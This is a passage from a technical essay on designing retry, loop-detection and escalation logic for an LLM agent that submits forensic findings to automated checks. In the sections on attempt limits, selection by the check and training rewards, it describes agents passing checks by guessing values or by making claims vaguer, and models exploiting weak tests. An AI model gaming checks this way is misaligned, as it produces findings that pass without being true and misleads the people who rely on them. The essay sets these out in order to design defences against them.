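Retries can also damage correct findings. The calculations above treat a rejected finding as lost unless a retry succeeds, but some checks only raise a warning, and the software could keep the original. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) analyses this situation. If a check flags *n* answers, a share *π* of them are wrong, retries repair a share *R* of the wrong ones and spoil a share *D* of the right ones, the net gain is

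*n*[*πR* − (1 − *π*)*D*]

Suppose 60 of 100 flagged findings are wrong, and retries repair 20% of these but spoil 30% of the 40 right ones. The retries then repair 12 findings and spoil 12, for no net gain. In the paper's test, which had a budget of 540 retries, replacing every flagged answer gained only 8 correct answers, while using further tests to choose between the old and new answers gained 15.

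### Retrying, dropping and silent repair

The simplest alternative to a retry is to drop the failed finding. This keeps the probability of a false acceptance at its first-attempt level, 5% in the example, and requires no further model calls. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) extracts values from test records and deletes any whose quotation fails a check. With additional rules for particular fields, every remaining value from one model, Qwen-plus, was correct. However, the researchers finalised those rules after looking at the errors, so accuracy on new records would probably be lower.

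Dropping every finding that fails the check also discards findings that the agent could have repaired. In a study of medical answers, Zhang and colleagues looked at claims that the model's quotations supported only in part. They gave another LLM the guideline sections that the model had read and asked it to copy out a passage supporting the rest of the claim. Code then checked the passage against the source. The LLM returned a matching passage for 87% to 98% of the claims, depending on the model. This suggests that a retry could repair many incomplete quotations. The share of successful repairs would probably be lower than these figures, because the code confirmed only that the passages existed, and the LLM alone judged whether they supported the claim.

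In *silent repair*, code changes the finding to match the source and accepts it without telling the agent. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes a citation-checking system in which an LLM selects evidence but may paraphrase it. Code looks for an identical source sentence, then for one that contains the LLM's text or is contained in it, and finally for one with enough words in common. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), a study of court opinions, also aligns the model's text with the original, and reports that this effectively eliminated hallucinations. Alignment guarantees that the final words come from the source, but it can't show that the model chose the right passage.

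For finding A, silent repair would replace 1233 with 1332. The number would be correct, but the agent would continue investigating with the wrong parent in mind, and nobody would know that it had misread the record. If the agent had cited the wrong record, the repair would insert a value unrelated to its claim. Handschuh and colleagues exclude silent repair for this reason. They don't even allow code to turn the German "ja" into "yes". They accept a correction without another model call only if it follows from trusted facts, and the system then records it as a separate conclusion with its own proof.

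If the agent only names a field and code prints the value, this problem doesn't arise, because the agent states no value for the code to overrule. If the agent states a value anyway and it differs from the field's, the software should record the difference, as Microsoft's system does, because the agent may have misunderstood the evidence.

For most findings, one or two retries with a specific instruction seem a reasonable default. Dropping the finding is better when a false acceptance would do serious harm, or when a complete search found nothing to support any version of it. Silent repair is acceptable mainly for differences that can't change the meaning, such as extra spaces, which normalisation already handles.

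### Why to log the first failure

The software should keep the first version of every finding, along with the failed rule, the instruction it sent and each later version. Otherwise a high initial error rate can go unnoticed in the final report. In the supported case above, the checks reject 25% of the findings at first, but only 1.6% are still rejected after three attempts. Airbnb's agent may have a similar gap, but its developers didn't log the rejections.

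The log also helps the developer find faults in the checks. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, some correct quotations failed because the database added a backslash before each quotation mark in the source text but not in the quotation. An agent told to copy the text exactly could have failed every retry. A developer who saw many rejected strings containing quotation marks in the log could find the bug quickly.

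A reviewer can also use the log to estimate the numbers in the calculation. The code can count *r* directly, but a person must examine a sample of accepted findings to estimate *t* and *f*. Findings that passed at the first attempt are worth sampling separately from those that needed a retry. If the second group contains more errors, the retries may be helping the agent satisfy the checks without improving its evidence.

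## Recognising a repeated failure

When a retry fails, the software has to decide whether to allow another. An agent that makes a new mistake may be getting closer to a correct finding, but one that repeats an earlier mistake probably isn't. Code can distinguish these cases if a developer has defined exactly when two failures count as the same.

### A key for each failed attempt

The code can compute a *key* from each failed attempt, which is a short list of the facts that identify the mistake. For findings about forensic records, a reasonable key is

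*key* = (subject, record, field, rule, *N*(*value*))

where *rule* is the check that failed and *N* is the same normalisation as in the quotation check. A failed attempt is a *repeat* if any earlier failed attempt has the same key.

Suppose the agent submits finding A with parent 1233 and learns that the field holds another value. It starts rearranging the digits instead of rereading the record. The subject, record, field and rule stay the same, so only the value can change the key.

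| Attempt | Value | Same key as the previous attempt? | Same key as any earlier attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1233 | – | – |
| 2 | 1323 | No | No |
| 3 | 1233 | No | Yes, attempt 1 |

Code that compares each attempt only with the previous one finds no repeat here, and never would if the agent kept alternating between the two numbers. If the code keeps all the earlier keys, it detects the cycle at attempt 3. It also catches longer cycles, such as those in *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), where an agent trying to open a lockbox might move joints A, B and C and later return to the same sequence. *TIDE* (2026) is stricter and counts a loop only when the same cycle occurs twice in a row. That may suit scoring finished runs, but a live check would waste attempts waiting for the second cycle.

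### Keys that are too fine or too coarse

A key is too specific if it includes something that can change while the mistake stays the same. For example, if the key includes the agent's sentence, "process 1233 started rundll32.exe" and "the parent of rundll32.exe is 1233" count as different failures, so a repeated mistake can go undetected when the agent rewords it.

Identifiers and timestamps cause the same problem. In a 2024 code review, *Fix/update controller is_stuck()*, a developer suggested that a loop check should ignore each command's identifier, and a reviewer agreed that only the content mattered. *Agent Stuck Detector*, from the documentation of the open-source coding agent OpenHands, describes a comparison that ignores identifiers but includes the agent's written thought. An agent that repeats a command with a new explanation could therefore go undetected.

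*Loop Detection* in OpenClaw, another open-source agent, ignores run times, session identifiers and process numbers when it compares the results of shell commands. A forensic checker can't ignore every process number, because a finding may be about one.

A key is too coarse if it leaves out something that shows progress. Suppose a finding gives both the wrong name and the wrong parent for process 3720, and the check stops at the first wrong field. The agent corrects the name, and the check then fails on the parent. If the key contains only the subject and the rule, the second failure looks like a repeat, because both times a field didn't hold the stated value. Adding the field to the key distinguishes the two failures.

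*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such near-repeats are by running the small model Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into tool-use tasks. In 76% of the tasks, the agent called a tool again with only slightly different arguments, or with different arguments that gave the same result. These calls were more frequent in tasks the agent solved than in tasks it failed, so a detector that treated them as repeats would have interrupted a lot of useful work.

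The software should check a resubmitted finding again, even if it is identical, instead of refusing it automatically. After an "unavailable" verdict on a claim of injected code, for example, the agent may run malfind and correctly resubmit the same finding. The key should also include the outcome, because a change from "unavailable" to "refuted" means that the agent has learned something.

### What merged refusals hide

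*witness* uses a key of this kind to keep its log short. It treats two refusals as the same if they have the same finding type, claim and reason, so the 564 refusals in the developer's large test appear as 406 log entries.

This distorts any rate a reader calculates from the log. The tool rejected 564 of 1,083 claims, or 52%. Someone who took the 406 entries as the number of rejections and added the 519 accepted findings to get the total would calculate 44%.

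The merged log also doesn't show whether an agent made a mistake once or ninety times. In this test, the merged refusals probably weren't repeated attempts. The script applied the same error patterns to many records, so several records could have produced the same sentence and the same reason for refusal. Merging those cases hides how many records an error affected. The rule would also be too strict for detecting repeats, because it includes the wording of the claim and would treat a reworded claim as a new failure.

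It is safer to store every failed attempt and merge repeats only for display, with a count beside each entry. The report stays short, and the developer can still see how often a rule rejected an attempt.

### Repeat limits and attempt limits

A *repeat limit* restricts how often the agent may fail with the same key. An *attempt limit* restricts how often it may fail at the same finding in any way. The code for both is short:

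```
after_failure(f):
    attempts[f.machine, f.subject, f.type] += 1
    failures[key(f)] += 1
    if the attempt count has reached its limit:   return STOP
    if the count for this key has reached its limit:   return REPEAT
    return RETRY
```

After REPEAT, the software has to change something before the next attempt, or stop.

With only a repeat limit, an agent could continue as long as it made a different mistake each time. The digits of 1233 have 12 arrangements, one of which is the correct number, 1332. An agent that never tried the same arrangement twice would reach it within 12 attempts and pass the check without having read the record. If it chose at random, two retries after 1233 would give it a 2 in 11 chance (about 18%) of finding 1332. Each extra attempt at an unsupported finding adds to the risk of false acceptance, so the total number of attempts also needs a limit.

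With only an attempt limit, the agent can waste most of its attempts. If the limit is ten and the agent alternates between 1233 and 1323, the last eight attempts are all repeats. The developer could lower the limit to three, but this would also stop an agent that was fixing several separate errors one at a time.

The attempt counter needs a coarser key than the repeat counter. In the code above, its key combines the machine, the subject and the type of finding, so the agent can't reset the count by citing another record. The agent could still reset it by changing the declared type, which is a reason to limit the whole run as well. Calute, a Python agent framework, allows 25 tool calls per turn by default, in addition to its limits on repeats.

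The toolkit from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, lets a developer block a repeated call without stopping the run. OpenRouter warns that the model can then keep retrying the blocked call forever unless a separate stop condition ends the run.

### Loop detectors in agent frameworks

Several open-source frameworks include loop detectors that examine tool calls in general, which covers rejected findings if the agent submits them through a tool. Besides the frameworks already named, the coding agent Crush has a detector in *loop_detection.go*, and Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* describes one for agents written in Python.

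| Framework | What it counts | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | The same action with the same result | 4 |
| | The same action ending in an error | 3 |
| | Two action-result pairs that alternate | 6 cycles |
| OpenClaw | Repeated, alternating or unproductive polling calls among the last 30 | Warning at 10, critical at 20, circuit breaker at 30 |
| Crush | The same tool-call signature among the last 10 steps | More than 5 |
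| Calute | The same tool and arguments in a row | Warning at 3, critical at 5 |
| | Two tools that alternate | Warning at 4, critical at 6 |
| Vstorm | The same tool and arguments in a row | 3 |

None of these rules would flag finding A at its third attempt. Most of the thresholds are too high because the detectors are designed to stop runaway loops, and a rule that needs three identical calls in a row would never be triggered here. Crush counts calls that aren't adjacent, but it would never catch a strict alternation between two values, because each value appears only five times in any ten steps and the detector requires more than five.

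OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* has a similar gap. Calls to other tools don't reset a tool's streak, which is useful when the agent looks something up before resubmitting a finding. But any change to the tool's inputs resets it, so an agent alternating between 1233 and 1323 would never build up a streak. The detector in Google (2025) likewise stores only the last tool call's key and a repetition count.

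The frameworks also respond differently. *Module loop_guard*, from a Rust library, describes a detector that sends the model a message to take a step back at the first detection and stops it at the second. Detection is on by default in OpenHands and Vstorm's framework but off by default in OpenClaw, according to *Loop Detection*. OpenClaw recommends it for smaller models and considers it rarely necessary for flagship models.

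For findings, a much lower threshold seems appropriate, because the record doesn't change between attempts. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for low thresholds in text games. The system it describes uses a fast model to choose actions, and calls an LLM when the fast model proposes an action it has already tried a set number of times in the same observed state. The system solved 53 of 60 tasks when that number was one or two, and 47 when it was three.

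### How often agents repeat steps

Chen and colleagues count a repeat when an agent makes a call it has already made in the run and gets exactly the same result. The table gives the share of CodeGym tasks with at least one repeat. The last column covers runs in which the software replaced older parts of the history with a summary.

| Model | Full history | Summarised history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
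| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

Larger models therefore repeat too, although the strongest model in the table repeats least. The summaries began at 4,096 tokens, or at 1,400 for Gemini. Both figures are very low for current models, so the second column may overstate the problem in practice.

The pattern in finding A, where the agent changes an argument and then changes it back, was rare, occurring in 3.3% of tasks when Qwen3-8B had its full history. The odds of failure were about three times as high in those tasks, but there were only about ten of them per run.

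Yu and colleagues found far more repetition in Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of allowed actions without writing out its reasoning. In a navigation game, 84% of its steps repeated an action it had already taken at least twice in the same observed state. It solved all 36 games in which it made no such repeats, but only 3 of the 64 in which it did.

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) also reports a strong link between repeated actions and failure. Hard tasks may cause both, so the link doesn't prove that repetition makes agents fail. Jev solved 14 of the 44 household tasks in which it repeated itself, so not every repeat is hopeless. All these figures concern tool calls or moves in games, and the rates for rejected findings could be quite different.

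Blocking repeated calls doesn't necessarily lead an agent to try something different. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Reminding the model didn't reduce repetition either.

Blocking worked better for Jev. Its success rate in the navigation game rose from 39% to 62% when the software replaced repeated actions with Jev's next choice, and reached 97% when an LLM, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, took over for up to two actions after each detected repeat. For a rejected finding, the equivalent would be to let a stronger model read the record and make the next attempt.

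### What causes a repeat

Before choosing a response, the software or a reviewer should try to find out why the agent repeated the failure. A repeated failure has at least four possible causes, which leave different traces in the log.

| Cause | Observations that point to it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't fix the error | The record contains the correct value, and agents usually repair failures of this rule | Start afresh or use a stronger model |
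| The instruction is unclear | The agent changes parts that were right, and a reworded instruction leads to a repair | Rewrite the instruction |
| The evidence is missing | The outcome is "unavailable", or the agent tries several records and none supports the claim | Run the missing tool, or withdraw the finding |
| The rule is wrong | The agent resubmits the same value, and the raw output contains it where the agent said | Correct the rule and recheck earlier rejections |

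Sometimes the agent can't fix the error because its earlier attempt is no longer in its context. Chen and colleagues took 300 points in saved runs and either kept or deleted the record of the agent's latest call. Qwen3-8B repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. The corrective instruction should therefore list the values the check has already rejected. The list also makes it easier for the agent to guess by elimination, so the attempt limit has to stay low.

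An otherwise correct check can produce an unclear instruction, as when *witness* rightly rejected 57 claims but logged the wrong reason. The fault can also be in the agent's general instructions. Mulian and colleagues include separate tools that look for contradictions and missing edge cases in those instructions, so a developer can examine the prompt as well as the output. These tools use LLM judges, so their verdicts are only suggestions.

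The share of failures that agents repair under each rule can help identify why a finding keeps failing. If agents repaired 40 of 50 failures of a rule, one finding that keeps failing it probably has a problem of its own. If they repaired none of the 50, the instruction or the rule is a more likely cause. Calculating this share requires a log that keeps every attempt, because merging entries would change the counts of both failures and repairs.

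An agent resubmitting the same value is poor evidence that the rule is wrong. The model may have checked the record, but it may also have just copied its last attempt, as DeepSeek-Prover often did with its failed proofs. A person can find out whether the rule is wrong by comparing the rejected value with the raw output. If the value is in the cited field and the check still rejects it, the check is wrong and more retries can't help.

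## When a retry is unsafe and a person must decide

The agent shouldn't retry after some failures, even when it has retries left. A retry is useless if nothing has changed that could alter the verdict. It is *unsafe* if the attempt itself could cause harm or destroy evidence.

*witness* returned "unavailable" for the claim of injected code on the compromised machine, and rewording the claim would not change that result. The harness should run the missing tool, malfind, and then check the same finding again. This is safe because malfind reads a saved copy of the memory. On a running machine, any program an investigator starts takes up memory and may overwrite traces of the intrusion, so code should run a missing tool automatically only if the tool works on a copy.

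The parts of *witness* that read evidence have no functions for writing files or running commands, so no prompt can make an agent alter the evidence through them. An agent that also responds to intrusions needs more powerful tools, such as ones that isolate machines or reset passwords, and repeating those actions can do damage.

### Actions that change something outside

An action is *idempotent* if carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. If *a*(*s*) is the state that action *a* produces from state *s*, the condition is

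*a*(*a*(*s*)) = *a*(*s*) for every *s*

The command "isolate this machine from the network" is idempotent, but a command that toggles isolation isn't, because a second call would reconnect the machine. Sending an alert and transferring money aren't idempotent either.

An idempotent command can still do harm. An agent that deletes a log file destroys it whether it sends the command once or twice. Idempotence also holds only if nobody else acts between the two calls. If an agent isolates a machine, an analyst reconnects it, and a delayed retry then arrives, the machine loses its connection again.

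A retry is usually safe if the first call failed before the action started, for example because an argument was missing. Timeouts are harder to judge because the agent can't determine whether the request got lost, the action failed, or the action succeeded and only the reply got lost.

An *idempotency key* solves this problem if the server supports it:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a unique identifier for the intended action and saves it in the log.
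2. The harness sends this key with the request, and sends the same key with every retry.
3. The server carries out the action and stores the key together with the result.
4. If a request arrives with a key that the server already has, the server returns the stored result and does nothing else.

The harness has to create the key, because a model might write a new one for each retry, and the server would then treat every retry as a new action. The server has to save the key and the effect in a single step, or a crash between the two could still cause the action to be repeated. It should also return an error if a known key arrives with different arguments. Servers usually delete old keys after some time, so a very late retry has no protection.

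Without a key, the harness may be able to query the server for the machine's current state. If the machine is already isolated, no retry is needed. A response that it is not isolated is less reliable, because the first request may still be waiting in a queue.

```
after_timeout(action):
    if the action only reads data:            return RETRY
    if the server supports idempotency keys:  return RETRY WITH SAME KEY
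    if a status query shows the effect:       return DONE
    if the action is idempotent
       and nobody else has changed its target: return RETRY
    return ESCALATE
```

### Labels and lost replies in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a server offers tools and a client, the software around the model, calls them. A server can attach labels describing what a tool does. A March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists four relevant labels and the value a client should assume for each if it is missing.

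| Label | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy or overwrite something | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool interacts with outside entities | True |

By default, a client has to treat an unlabelled tool as destructive and unsafe to repeat. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the specification of 28 July, mentions no change to the labels.

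The post describes a tool with idempotentHint set to true as safe to retry on failure, but the label is only a claim by whoever runs the server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), clients must not trust such labels unless they trust the server, and a dishonest operator could label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Each label also applies to every call to a tool, although a general command-line tool can list files in one call and delete them in the next. A developer should therefore keep a separate list of tools the harness may retry, and use the labels only as a starting point.

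The July specification also leaves more of the retry problem to developers. Earlier versions let a client reconnect after a broken connection and receive the messages it had missed, but the new version removes this feature. If the connection breaks, the client loses the reply and must send the call again as a new request with a new identifier, so the server can't use the identifier to recognise a retry. The rule is probably meant only to specify the form of a retry, but a developer who follows it literally will build an unsafe client that repeats even a money transfer.

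A similar problem arises when a client closes the connection before receiving a response. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) specifies that closing the connection cancels the request. The server should then stop work as soon as practical, which may be too late to prevent the action, and it must not send any further messages about the request. The client therefore can't determine from that request whether the action went through.

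MCP's guidance for tools that keep state between calls recommends that one tool return an identifier, such as the number of a shopping basket, and that later calls include it. A developer could make a risky action safer to retry by splitting it in the same way. One call would prepare a transfer and return its identifier, and another would execute it, with the server refusing to execute the same transfer twice. If the reply to the first call got lost, the only result would be an unexecuted transfer.

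Asking a person for confirmation can cause a repeat. In the July version, a tool that needs more input returns a request for it, and the client then sends the original call again with the answer. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that this is a retry. A badly designed tool that did half its work before asking could repeat that half. TinyFish also quotes US National Security Agency guidance as stating that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". The guidance itself, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), says more generally that safe default behaviour depends on careful implementation and validation.

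The harness also needs to sort error messages by whether a retry is safe before passing them to the model. MCP treats both invalid arguments and failures of outside services as errors that a model can use to correct itself and try again. Retrying after an invalid date is fine because nothing has happened yet. But when a service fails, the action may already have taken effect, so prompting the model to retry could lead to a second transfer.

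### When the stored evidence has changed

Code can detect a changed record by its hash and a changed log by its hash chain. If either check fails, the harness should stop accepting findings. Otherwise the agent could correct its finding until it matched the altered record. If the harness ran the tool again and overwrote the record, it would also destroy the evidence of the change.

In *witness*, a broken chain blocks every later submission. If somebody deletes the records that support an accepted finding, a later recheck would find nothing and might treat the finding as refuted. Because *witness* compares its searchable records with the chain, it retracts the finding but gives destroyed evidence as the reason.

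Code can't determine why a record changed. An intruder, a failing disk and a bug in the harness can all produce the same mismatch, so a person has to investigate.

In the meantime, the software can safely rebuild the case in a separate, empty store. A *witness* command repeats every step from the saved tool output and compares the final hashes. It identifies the input files by their hashes, so a file with one changed character counts as missing. In a demonstration with thirteen claims, the rebuilt case contained the same three findings and ten rejections. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering because, according to the developer, the hashes can also differ if *witness* retracted findings while new ones were still coming in.

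### When the check gives no verdict

A check can crash, time out or lose its connection to the stored records. This differs from "unavailable", which means the check worked and found that a tool never ran. A failed check gives no information about the finding, so sending the finding back to the agent would be a mistake because the agent might change something that was right.

The harness can safely run the check again, since a check only reads data. Letting the finding through without a verdict is dangerous, because an intruder could then switch off the check by leaving text on the machine that crashes it. Tests of *witness* showed that this was realistic. A 194 KB string in a memory image expanded to 200 MB when the program decoded it, using 1.7 GB of memory and half a minute of processor time. In another test, the command that verifies the log crashed on a damaged entry instead of reporting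 it. The developer fixed both problems.

The harness can regularly test a check by giving it two findings with known verdicts. A version of finding A with parent 1233 must fail, and the corrected version with 1332 must pass. If either result is wrong, the harness should hold all findings and alert a person. If both are right and only one finding crashes the check, the harness can hold just that finding and treat its evidence as possibly hostile. The alert has to go out quickly, because an intruder who can crash the check can otherwise keep true findings from the people who need them.

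### When two checks disagree

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with an explicit rule for conflicting verdicts. A chatbot answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, and a separate program works out why an answer failed, for example because of missing documentation, a failed search or a broken tool. The program goes through 28 rules in order and applies the first that matches. Some rules use fixed tests, such as whether the answer mentions the wrong facility, and others use verdicts from an LLM.

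If a fixed test conflicts with an unreliable LLM verdict, the program sends the case to a person. If a verdict is missing, the program treats any condition that needs it as false, so a missing verdict can't trigger a diagnosis.

An LLM agent then audits the diagnosis by running its own search of the documentation. It may overturn the diagnosis only for seven kinds of rule whose inputs it can verify independently. For all other rules, the software leaves the diagnosis unchanged and records the disagreement for human review.

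The rules and the agent disagreed on 354 of 2,169 answers, or 16.3%. Among 98 answers that experts had labelled, the agent alone was right on ten and the rules alone on seven. These counts are small, but they give no reason to always trust one over the other.

The agent's stated confidence didn't resolve the disputes well either. When the software accepted the agent's diagnosis only at a confidence of 0.8 or more, it agreed with the experts on 67% of 45 test answers. With the seven kinds of rule, it agreed on 71%, a difference of about two answers. More importantly, the agent was often most confident where the rules already agreed with it. Jiang and colleagues chose the seven-rule policy because people can inspect it, and they acknowledge that accepting every proposal from the agent scored just as well on the test answers.

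### Selection by the check

In all the cases so far, code can recognise the problem even if a person has to solve it. It's much harder to recognise that the check is gradually favouring findings that pass over findings that are true. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The check passes some wrong findings.
2. The agent's attempts at a finding differ from one another.
3. The report contains only attempts that passed.
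4. Whether an attempt passes depends partly on things other than its truth, such as how vague it is.

The accepted findings will therefore contain more of whatever helps an attempt pass than the first drafts did. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend it or understand the check, because random variation between attempts is enough to cause it.

The first premise holds for any practical check. The second fails only if the agent resubmits the same text, which the repeat key detects. The third only describes what a check is for. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth.

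In Finding C, the private-address rule refutes the claim about an external command server. On the retry, the agent might write that svchost.exe made "a connection consistent with command-and-control traffic" and file this as a plain observation. The connection exists, but there may be no rule for observations that checks the rest of the sentence. A reader would still take it as a warning that the machine is compromised.

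Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of drafts for unsupported findings are vague, and that the check passes 40% of vague drafts but only 2% of precise ones. If 100 unsupported findings get one attempt each, 4 vague and 1.8 precise ones pass on average, so 69% of those accepted are vague. With up to three independent attempts, that share stays the same, but about 16 unsupported findings pass instead of 6. If the agent learns from its rejections that vague wording helps, the share rises too.

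The same pressure can weaken true findings. If an agent makes a precise, correct claim but cites incomplete evidence, it may eventually pass the check by making the claim vaguer, and the reader then never sees the useful detail.

The main reply is that a check tied to records leaves much less room for this. A comparison of record, field and value gives the same result however the agent words its claim. If code also writes the sentence from the bound values, vague wording can't help at all. I think this reply is right about individual values. It is weaker for conclusions, because the agent still chooses which records to cite and which type of finding to declare, so it can select true facts that together give a false impression.

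A person has to compare a finding's meaning with the evidence to tell whether selection has made it worse, but code can provide a warning sign. A developer could hide one rule from the agent and apply it only once, after all retries have finished. If findings that needed a retry fail the hidden rule more often than findings that passed the first time, the retries may be selecting for the visible rules. The comparison isn't conclusive, because findings that need a retry may be harder to get right.

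Jiang and colleagues used a similar safeguard when they revised their diagnostic program. They tested changes on 98 labelled answers and kept another 52 out of all design decisions. Agreement with the experts rose by about ten percentage points in both groups, so the revisions don't seem to have merely fitted the 98 answers used for testing. But that rise amounted to only five answers in the held-out group, and even a rewording that kept the same meaning changed 9 to 11 of 171 diagnoses.

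### Using the verdict as a training reward

Selection becomes more serious if a developer also uses the check's verdict to train the model. Whatever the agent learns about the check during one investigation usually disappears when the session ends. Training changes the model, so a habit that helps findings pass can build up over thousands of tasks and appear from the first attempt in new investigations.

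In research from 2025 and 2026, training with rewards that code can verify helped models improve at mathematics and programming, where passing the check is often close to doing the task. Some models were also reported to exploit weak tests, for instance by writing code that returned the expected outputs without solving the problem. This seems to be a greater risk for forensic conclusions than for mathematics, because the rules cover less of what makes a conclusion true.

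The reward also affects whether the model learns to withdraw a finding. Suppose a pass earns 1, a rejection costs *c* and a withdrawal earns 0. If the probability of passing is *p*, submitting the finding earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

which is positive when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). If rejections cost nothing, submitting always pays, however weak the evidence. With *c* = 1, it pays only above a 50% chance of passing, and with *c* = 3, only above 75%. This discourages hopeless submissions, but *p* is the probability of passing and not of being right. A wrong finding that the check can't detect still earns the full reward.

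After such training, the pass rate is also no longer a fair measure of accuracy, because the model was trained to pass the same test. The developer needs rules that were not used in the training, or people who review a sample of the accepted findings.

### What the software should do after each failure

The right response depends on the type of failure and on what the software can establish about it.

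| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The quotation or value doesn't match the cited record | Retry with a corrective instruction |
| The evidence refutes the conclusion | Retry only with a weaker claim that the records support, or withdraw the finding |
| The tool that would settle the claim never ran, and it works on a copy | Run the tool, then check the same finding again |
| The tool that would settle the claim needs a live machine | Escalate before running it |
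| The agent has reached its repeat limit | Stop, then start afresh, use a stronger model or escalate |
| The agent has reached its attempt limit | Stop, list the finding as unresolved, and escalate if it could affect the response |
| An action failed before it started | Retry with corrected arguments |
| An action timed out, and it only reads data or has an idempotency key | Retry, with the same key if there is one |
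| An action timed out, and nothing shows whether it took effect | Stop and escalate |
| A stored record or the log fails its integrity test | Stop accepting all findings and escalate |
| The check gives no verdict | Run the check again without the agent, then hold the finding and escalate |
| Two checks conflict and no rule settles the conflict | Escalate with both verdicts |

If several rows apply, the software should use the most cautious response. For example, an agent with two retries left for a misquoted value shouldn't use them if the stored record has changed.

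Any retry that uses costly outside resources also needs a separate limit. Jiang and colleagues plan to let an agent reproduce users' problems on real supercomputers, limited to three build attempts, thirty minutes and one hour of computing on a single machine. They have not yet run this part of the system.

### What to hand over

A person who takes over a case needs enough information to decide it without repeating the whole investigation. The hand-over should contain the finding, the records it cites, every rejected attempt with the rule it broke, and the reason the software stopped. If the agent took any outside actions, the reviewer also needs to know which succeeded and which have an unknown effect.

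The intruder's real command domain in the SANS case, which *witness* classed as unproven, makes a good example. A hand-over could look like this, with invented attempts and an invented deadline:

```
Decision:   Should we block www.venetodns.trade?
Finding:    The domain is the intruder's command server.
Records:    The name occurs among loose strings from memory.
Attempts:   1. Rejected, no link to a program that ran
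            2. Rejected, same rule, different record
Stopped:    None of the stored records can supply the link.
Needed:     Logs of executed programs from the disk image
Deadline:   18:00
If no answer: Block the domain for 24 hours.
              Keep the finding as unproven.
```

The reviewer should see the cited records as raw text, because an agent's summary may contain the error that the reviewer is looking for. The software must also display this text safely, because an intruder can leave characters in a file name that change what a terminal shows. The tests for *witness* include attacks of this kind.

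The last two lines of the example separate the finding from the protective action. If nobody answers, the finding must not become confirmed. Likewise, in Jiang and colleagues' system, an unanswered case stays "uncertain" and never counts as agreement. But leaving the domain open could do more harm than mistakenly blocking it for a day, so the team may reasonably decide in advance to block it temporarily if nobody answers.

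When an action's effect is unknown, the safe default is usually not to repeat it. But if an agent can't tell whether it has isolated a compromised machine, doing nothing may leave an intruder connected. Isolating a machine twice has the same effect as isolating it once, so a team may prefer to repeat the command, provided nobody has deliberately reconnected the machine.

The log should record the decision as well as the closing of the case. Jiang and colleagues examined 2,211 threads of support requests and found that 18% of those marked complete had not been resolved, while another 319 had been resolved but nobody had marked them.

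### The limits of human review

Escalation helps only if reviewers have time to look at the cases. In the earlier example with 100 findings, a reviewer would receive 39 if the software escalated every finding after its first failure. Allowing up to three attempts reduces that to about 18, but roughly three more wrong findings end up in the report.

About 17 of those 18 cases have no correct version. A reviewer who confirms one rejection after another may stop reading them and could miss the one correct finding. Listing the reason for stopping helps the reviewer spend less time on claims that a complete search failed to support and more on claims where the evidence was incomplete.

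A high number of escalations can also point to a faulty check. In AskALCF, the program at first couldn't determine the cause for 900 of 2,174 answers. For 684 of them, the test of the search results had returned no verdict. After Jiang and colleagues revised that test and other parts of the program, the number of answers without a known cause fell from 900 to 309. If a reviewer needed ten minutes per case, which is only a guess, this would cut the work from 150 hours to about 52.

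Permission requests add to the workload. MCP recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but Model Context Protocol reports that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer to run their agents in a restricted environment. Asking for approval only when an action would change something seems a sensible compromise, since people who must approve hundreds of harmless searches will probably approve a harmful action too.

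Even a reviewer with enough time can be misled by *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Studies of doctors reading medical images have found that wrong suggestions from an AI system made their judgements less accurate, and that experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Forensic reviewers may react differently, but a fluent explanation from an agent seems likely to influence them similarly.

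This could also affect the expert labels in AskALCF. The review screen shows the program's diagnosis and the LLM agent's assessment before the expert decides, and about two thirds of the 150 labelled answers had only one expert label. If the experts tended to accept what they saw, the reported agreement between the program and the experts would be too high. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure this effect.

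A better procedure for important findings is to show the reviewer only the question and the raw records at first, and to reveal the agent's finding and the earlier verdicts after the reviewer has recorded an answer. This takes longer, so a team might reserve it for findings that could lead to drastic action. The team can also mix in cases with known answers, including wrong findings with convincing explanations, to measure how often reviewers accept a wrong finding.

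## What a passed check does not show

A finding can pass every check and still be false. A check confirms a narrow fact, such as that a string occurs in a record, but a reader who sees that a finding has passed will usually assume it is true.

Suppose code has confirmed that a quotation is in the record a finding cites. To conclude that the finding is true, one needs four further premises:

1. The source is right. It concerns the right person or machine, is up to date, and is correct on this point.
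2. The quotation keeps its context, so it means the same in the finding as in the source.
3. The quotation supports the whole claim.
4. The finding leaves out nothing that would change the conclusion.

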